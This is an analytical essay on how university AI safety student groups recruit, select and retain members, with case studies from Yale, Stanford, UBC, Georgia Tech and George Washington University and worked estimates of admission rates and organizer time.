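A softer pitch can still reach people who would have ignored a stronger one. Organizers at the University of Buenos Aires at first described their course as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society, and introduced catastrophic risk through the readings. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular and found that the subject was much broader. But naming the danger in the advertisement helps a technical group, because students who only want free ML training learn early that the club has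 another purpose, and students who worry about AI know that the club is for them.

A group can use both pitches in one email, with a technical puzzle in the first line and the reason it matters in the second. HAIST sometimes gave different readings to different sections to see which worked better. An organizer could test pitches the same way by sending different emails to two similar classes and comparing how many people from each are still attending in the sixth week.

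### Choosing among applicants

Organizers at the workshop voted 9 to 2 in favour of accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses, provided the group has enough applicants. They preferred a minimum standard to a fixed acceptance rate. They also voted 9 to 3 against choosing talent over motivation. In the example they discussed, a highly motivated person with no experience of computer science or ML applied to a technical course, and most of those voting would have accepted them.

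Overall, the votes favour a group that turns many people away, though not mainly for lack of ML skill. Practice varied more than the votes suggest. Some groups admitted only students in their third year or above who had taken an ML course, while others stayed fairly open, and all agreed on making exceptions for especially exciting applicants. These were the opinions of a few people at one workshop, and the organizers who wrote them up called them rough early guesses.

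Few groups have checked whether they choose well. Yale's effective altruism club did, and McCurdy and Woodside published the results in *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* (2021). Interviewers scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria and admitted roughly the top 15. The club later ranked the people it had admitted by how involved they became, from club president down to those who dropped out and never returned. The correlations between the interview ranking and the later ranking were -0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and -0.07 for the four cohorts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

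Commenters objected that Yale had compared only the people it let in. Among professional basketball players, height has little to do with pay, but a team that ignored height when hiring would do badly. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for the spring cohorts, so the scores should have had a chance to prove useful. But the cohorts were tiny, and the results are compatible with anything from a strong positive to a strong negative relationship. Yale was also trying to predict enthusiasm for effective altruism, which is different from spotting a future ML researcher. The club seems right to have concluded only that interviews took a lot of time and that, after two years, it had no evidence they helped. It decided to admit everyone above a basic standard, space permitting.

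Organizers at the London School of Economics then ran a similar check on their effective altruism club. Total scores didn't predict later involvement there either, but an organizer traced this to how the club had combined the separate scores, some of which were informative.

An application form for a technical group should therefore assess skill and motivation separately. To test skill, it could ask which courses an applicant has taken and include a short problem or a request to explain a past project. To test motivation, it could present a one-page argument about AI risk and ask for its weakest step, which takes some thought and doesn't reward agreement. An applicant who scores 5 for skill and 1 for motivation has the same total as one who scores 1 and 5, but the first might enjoy a single research talk and the second might do well in a beginners' cohort. MAIA's membership application already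 has separate technical and non-technical portions.

Groups can use the length of the application form to test motivation. Organizers at the 2024 workshop favoured applications that take at least 15 minutes, even for courses that accept everyone, because people who won't spend that long are likely to drop out. Commenters on the Yale results warned that a very long form selects students who would have become involved anyway and puts off busy people who don't yet know whether the course is worth their time. An hour-long form makes more sense for membership, when applicants know what they are applying for.

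Georgia Tech's organizers found selection "noisy" and lost several great applicants for lack of space, so they recommend running more courses. A group that can't run more could draw lots among borderline applicants and keep everyone's scores. After a few semesters, it would know more about how well it judges applicants than Yale could, because chance, rather than its interviewers, would have chosen among the borderline applicants.

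### Why graduate students are hard to attract

Graduate students need less training, which makes them especially appealing to organizers who expect AI to automate research soon. Most organizers at the 2024 workshop had found graduate students hard to attract, especially when none were already helping to run the group or taking part in it. Doctoral students usually already have an adviser, a research topic and colleagues, so a weekly discussion among beginners offers them little.

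The workshop advised giving graduate students a position of responsibility, such as leading a reading group or mentoring a project, or at least asking them to give a talk on their research. HAIST did this on a large scale by having doctoral students teach its introductory course. The drawback was that most of the club's ordinary members, who were too busy for the research programme, had no chance to facilitate. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends approaching graduate students individually with papers related to their work.

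Reading groups on current research can keep graduate students involved, but they stay small. MAIA's group on the science of deep learning had around eight active participants. It produced research ideas and kept experienced members interested, but it didn't bring in new people, which was its original purpose. Georgia Tech's reading group for graduate students also averaged about eight, with five regulars. An organizer who knows one willing doctoral student would probably do better to ask that student to start a group and personally invite colleagues than to email the whole department again.

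## How groups recruit across majors and what came of it

While organizers at Harvard and MIT were advertising in advanced technical classes, one at Stanford planned to invite almost everybody. In *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi laid out the plan in 2022 for Stanford AI Alignment, a new club that had split off from Stanford's effective altruism group that spring. The older group's organizers had seen emails about an AI speaker draw people they had never met to their dinners. Some of these people had heard of the group's introductory course but decided not to apply.

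### The Stanford plan

Organizers would write to university-wide mailing lists and to clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, and would ask professors for a few minutes at the start of class. In the draft invitation, Mukobi wrote that the field needed students of engineering, policy, social science, entrepreneurship and communication. Anyone interested could come to an hour-long session with free food and books, watch a talk of about 20 minutes, discuss it, and sign up for a reading group with a name and email address.

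Organizers would then use the reading groups to sort participants. Most would follow a technical curriculum, while public policy students and others better suited to governance would follow a separate one. Organizers would put non-technical students together so that they didn't feel out of place. Mukobi expected many participants to drop out and didn't mind losing those who found they didn't want to work on AI safety. The plan included reminders, snacks and guest experts to keep promising participants from leaving because they were bored or had forgotten the reading.

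Those who finished the course, stayed interested and seemed promising would become core members. They would get regular one-on-one meetings, weekly coworking sessions and help finding a job. The club would therefore advertise very widely but give most of its individual attention to a few people.

In a note added in June 2023, Mukobi wrote that the club's first year had been quite successful but had "diverged significantly" from some of these plans. Mukobi didn't say what changed, so Stanford's first year can't count as a test of the plans.

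### When a wider search finds better people

Mukobi anticipated the objection that AI safety needs a few exceptional people more than many good ones, and replied that this is a reason to search widely. If a few people achieve far more than everyone else, a club that reaches more students will reach more of those few. Mukobi believed that university groups were missing many exceptional students, who went into finance, technology or consulting without hearing about AI safety. Mukobi also doubted that governance, operations, security and field-building needed only exceptional people.

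The argument holds for the number of exceptional people who apply, but not necessarily for the number admitted. Suppose a club can teach 40 people. If it advertises only in advanced ML classes, 50 people apply, 5 of them exceptional. If it advertises to the whole campus, 200 apply, 10 of them exceptional. If the organizers can't tell who is exceptional and draw lots, they will admit on average four exceptional people from the 50 applicants but only two from the 200.

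The narrow search can admit at most five exceptional applicants. To match that with the broad search, the organizers would have to admit five of the ten exceptional applicants but only 35 of the other 190. An exceptional applicant would need nearly three times an ordinary applicant's chance of getting in. Yale's experience with interview scores suggests that organizers shouldn't assume they can select that well.

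Mukobi's plan avoids the problem by letting everyone into a reading group and choosing among them afterwards. But a club that can teach only 40 people can't admit all 200 applicants. A wider search therefore helps a club that has empty places or judges applicants well, but it can hurt one that already has more good applicants than it can teach.

Mukobi also noted that the argument assumes some exceptional people won't discover AI safety on their own, and thought this especially likely for work other than technical research. An email to the whole campus makes little difference if it reaches a brilliant programmer a year before they would have found the field anyway, but it might make much more difference to a law student who has never thought of AI as a legal career.

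A broad group also takes more time to run after recruitment. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an organizer who led Oxford's group for a year describes trying to appeal to philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists at once. The organizer concluded that this was far too ambitious and that the group had served many audiences in a mediocre way instead of one very well. Yet the organizer also regretted that so few members could take over the group. It had aimed to attract technical students interested in research, and most of them were poor at organizing and considered research more prestigious. Oxford might have done better with a technical programme and a deliberate search for two or three good organizers than with events for five disciplines.

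### The first year at the University of British Columbia

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe the 2024–25 academic year at the University of British Columbia, which has over 60,000 students. They hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety. Their launch event drew more than 50 people, and 58 applied for the technical introductory course in the first term. They accepted 32 and divided them into four groups by timetable and technical knowledge. In the second term, 26 people applied.

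Notices in department newsletters worked best by far and took little effort. The organizers sent a short text to the staff who ran each newsletter. Stalls at two club fairs collected about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising people. Lucy and Josh advise other groups to advertise widely, since posting a finished text in several places is quick, and to filter people later through applications.

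The club recruited one of its strongest participants through a conversation at a dance class. Lucy happened to mention AI timelines to someone who turned out to know about AI safety and have relevant research experience. He came to the club's events and later got into MATS and Anthropic's research fellowship. His case only partly supports Mukobi's argument, because although he joined through a conversation rather than a newsletter, he had found the subject without the club.

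At the first and last sessions of the autumn course, participants used a five-point scale to rate the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The mean rose from 3.41 (22 answers) to 3.69 (16 answers), while the median stayed at 3.5. Participants answered anonymously, so the organizers couldn't match anyone's first answer with their last.

The people who left could explain the whole rise. The 22 first answers add up to about 75 points and the 16 last answers to about 59. If the 16 had also answered at the start and hadn't changed their minds, the other six would have started with 16 points between them, an average of about 2.7, slightly below neutral. Slightly less interested people could plausibly have dropped out. But if the six had averaged 4 and left because they were busy, the remaining 16 would have started at about 3.2 and risen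 by half a point.

An average is also a poor measure for a club that hopes to change a few careers. One person moving from 1 to 5 would raise the mean of 16 answers by 0.25, which is almost the whole difference. For better data, a group could ask each participant to invent a code word and write it on both forms. Organizers could then pair the answers without knowing who wrote them.

Josh, who taught one of the groups, didn't get the impression that people were changing their plans either. Josh suggests this was because paid jobs seemed out of reach, the city had no major AI safety employer, and some students had to think about money or their families' expectations. Attempts to get people to do small projects also failed. Nobody did one over the reading break, and only two people came to a one-day event just before exams.

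The later careers look more encouraging. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants now working in AI safety, and had hoped for at least four within two years. They guess that the club helped cause at least some of these moves, though some of the seven might have entered the field anyway. If all seven came from the roughly 50 people who took part in the club's programmes, that would be about one in seven. The post doesn't say what the seven had studied.

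The founders' clearest regret was the range of topics they chose. They defined AI safety to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction, partly because the organizers had different concerns. Most members came for the present-day problems and kept asking to discuss them. These members consistently outnumbered the people worried about extinction, although the founders had meant to emphasize extreme risks. The founders advise a club with that purpose to start small, establish the focus among its first members, and then expand. Such a club could still recruit from every department.

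### Two years at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative received over 160 applications for its technical introductory course in 2024–25 and ran 16 groups of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20 percent of participants became engaged members. They also estimated that over 90 percent of the initiative's organizers and engaged members had taken the course. The group sizes imply 96 to 128 participants, so the course would have produced at most 25 engaged members.

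Yixiong and Parv describe the course as "high recall and low precision", meaning that it catches most of the right people along with many others. Their figures are better evidence of low precision than of high recall, because they don't cover people who never applied. The course is the main way into the group, so most members will have taken it even if it misses many suitable students on campus.

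The group advertised most effectively through separate mailing lists for particular majors and degree levels, which reached many students while still targeting specific groups. These lists worked better than campus display screens or word of mouth. An organizer can email public policy students as easily as computer science students. Even so, as part of their shift towards graduate students, Yixiong and Parv planned to advertise less to undergraduates and hoped a good reputation would attract the best ones anyway.

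The group's next report, *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, came out in July 2026. By then the group was running technical and policy courses and had received 359 applications over two terms, about a third of them for policy.

| Term and course | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted | Applicants who were undergraduates | Applicants who weren't students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
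| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% | 67 | 29 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% | 19 | 38 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% | 50 | 3 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% | 15 | 3 |

The policy course drew 94 applications in the autumn, but only one applicant in five was an undergraduate and two in five weren't students. Most of those accepted that term took part online. The 94 applications therefore overstate how many students on campus wanted a governance track. The technical course accepted half of its graduate student applicants that autumn but only 27 percent of its undergraduate applicants.

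Since the previous report, more than 15 members had found paid fellowships or full-time jobs. They went to MATS, the AI evaluation organization METR, the Horizon Fellowship for technology policy and the Georgia House of Representatives, among other places. The report doesn't break them down by major or course. Dividing 15 by the roughly 169 people accepted that year wouldn't give a success rate, because some of the 15 had joined earlier. For example, Parv, now chief of staff at METR, was already an organizer in 2024–25.

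The organizers call the introductory courses their most impactful activity because they find talented people there. They credit individual meetings with much of what happens next, and the leaders hold about four a week with newcomers, on top of regular meetings among organizers. One conversation with a doctoral student, Glenn Matlin, led to a long exchange about his research, and he later joined MATS and began setting up an organization. In an April 2026 Georgia Tech news story, Matlin also credits the introductory course with helping him apply to MATS. Both the conversation and the course may have helped, but Matlin was already doing research and recruiting undergraduates for his own projects, which most newcomers are not in a position to do.

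The retrospective advises organizers to keep looking for talent during the course and then spend their best people's time on a few motivated members. It suggests looking for impressive work in someone's own field, clear thinking, a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes, and reliability. Almost everyone who had won a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early. This supports following up with keen people quickly, but it doesn't show that slower starters lack potential, since organizers who invest in early enthusiasts will see more of them succeed.

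The group chooses new organizers through a two-week trial in which candidates do real tasks. The trial shows how quickly they reply, whether they finish their work and how they work with others, which an interview rarely does. It could be especially useful in a group that recruits across majors, because a history student can show a talent for running programmes without knowing any ML.

Training with little personal contact went badly. About 40 people joined groups that worked through the ARENA coding curriculum and could request mentoring, but only two still work with the initiative. The organizers replaced these groups with self-contained workshops of two to three hours.

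### Running a governance track

An organizer at the University of Southern California, commenting on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, asked whether recruiting non-technical members for a governance track was worth the effort when all the existing members were stronger in technical subjects. Other groups' later experience suggests it can be, if policy students have real work to do and someone to teach them well.

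Georgia Tech's group drew in public policy students by answering government consultations. In early 2025 the US government asked for public comments on two national AI plans. The group put out a call for participants, chose about 12 people, and wrote its responses over roughly three weeks. Public policy students and faculty took part directly for the first time, and the project grew into a permanent governance working group. That February, a demonstration for Congress of how to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards had also renewed interest in governance.

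Responding to a government consultation gives a policy student a deadline, an actual reader and a finished document to show an employer. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends treating a response as a research project on one to three of the government's questions and asking a professor to supervise. Consultations come at irregular times, so they suit a recruiting project or a follow-up to a course better than a weekly programme.

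AISST's policy course at Harvard is a good model for the weekly programme. Groups meet over a meal for two hours a week for eight weeks, and participants do no work between meetings. Organizers try to group people with similar backgrounds. The syllabus includes questions that a politics student can contribute to in the first week, such as how to weigh a pause in AI development against international cooperation or American dominance.

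At UBC, by contrast, the organizers had nobody to teach a governance course, so they ran a drop-in reading group. Its topics included California's vetoed AI safety bill, the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed AI law. About five people came each week, and the facilitators spent two to four hours choosing readings and planning each session. Lucy and Josh recommend asking for more commitment. Borrowing a finished syllabus would also save most of the preparation time.

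A group can also ask for too much commitment. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* (Robins, 2026) describes a club started in January 2026 at George Washington University. Participants in its most demanding programme had to write a policy memo of think-tank quality over eight weekly workshops. Twelve people signed up and five finished. Many skipped workshops or came without having done the work. Robins would replace the programme with a reading group and encourage memos only from those who want to write them.

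Robins had deliberately kept the club accessible to non-technical students and open to people with any view of AI risk. By the end of term, most members probably couldn't explain what a GPU was or how training a model differs from running it. Most of the memos were about subjects such as deepfakes, mental health chatbots and economic growth, and left out the catastrophic risks that had led Robins to start the club. UBC had the same trouble with its broad definition of AI safety. Robins still wouldn't require members to agree about extreme risks, but would make sure they understood the arguments.

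A governance course could deal with both problems in its first two weeks, with one meeting on the technical basics and one on the case for catastrophic risk. Participants would then have some basis for judging whether a rule on chips or safety testing would help.

Robins saved a lot of work by starting the club inside the university's largest international affairs society. The society already had a mailing list, official status, outside contacts and some money, so the new club didn't have to register or get its posters approved. For a technical group, the easiest way to reach policy students may be a joint project with the club they already attend. *AI Safety University Organizing*, the write-up of the 2024 organizers' workshop, also favours separate activities for each audience, but warns against running more programmes than organizers can support well.

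### What four organizers can support: an illustration

Mukobi roughly estimated what one organizer could do in 10 hours a week. Two reading groups of eight would take four hours, five half-hour individual meetings would take two and a half, and one event would take the remaining three and a half. That would support 16 fellows (participants in the introductory course) and 5 core members. Four organizers could support 64 fellows and 20 core members in a combined 40 hours a week.

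If fewer than 20 percent of the fellows become engaged members, as at Georgia Tech, one term produces at most 12. This is only an illustration, since it combines one university's plan with another's results and treats Mukobi's core members as equivalent to Georgia Tech's engaged members.

| What the group does | Fellows | Organizer hours a week | Engaged members after one term |
|---|---|---|---|
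| Follows Mukobi's budget | 64 | 40 | at most 12 |
| Halves admission, choosing no better than chance | 32 | 32 | at most 6 |
| Halves admission, but keeps everyone who would have stayed | 32 | 32 | at most 12 |
| Adds two governance groups of eight | 80 | 46 to 48 | at most 15 |

In the first term, the group has time to support 20 core members but finds only 12, so reaching more suitable students would help. If it finds another 12 in the second term and nobody leaves, it will have 24, more than it can support. From then on, extra applicants help only if they are better than those the group would otherwise admit.

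Admitting half as many fellows would free up eight hours a week, enough for 16 more individual meetings, so each of the 32 fellows could have one every two weeks. To still get the original 12 engaged members, the group would need to raise its conversion rate from under 20 percent to nearly 40 percent, through better selection, the extra meetings or both. Georgia Tech's organizers would probably expect the meetings to help, but they haven't measured by how much.

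Two extra governance groups would need four hours of meetings, plus two to four hours of preparation if the facilitators plan everything themselves, as at UBC. In Mukobi's budget, each of the four organizers runs one event a week, which is more than most clubs need, so they could find this time by running two fewer. The table uses the same retention rate for policy and technical students, though none of these groups has published separate rates. At Georgia Tech, policy students finish courses more often than technical students, but they can't become engaged members if the group has nothing for them to do next.

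The budget is also optimistic for a new club. Robins spent about 15 hours a week on the George Washington group, and about five other organizers spent around five hours each. That comes to the same 40 hours, but it supported 12 people in the writing programme, a series of public events and about a dozen active members. Four new organizers might do better to begin with three or four reading groups, one of them on governance. At Georgia Tech's rate, a governance group of eight would produce one or two engaged members, too few for a separate weekly meeting but enough to lead a response to the next consultation.
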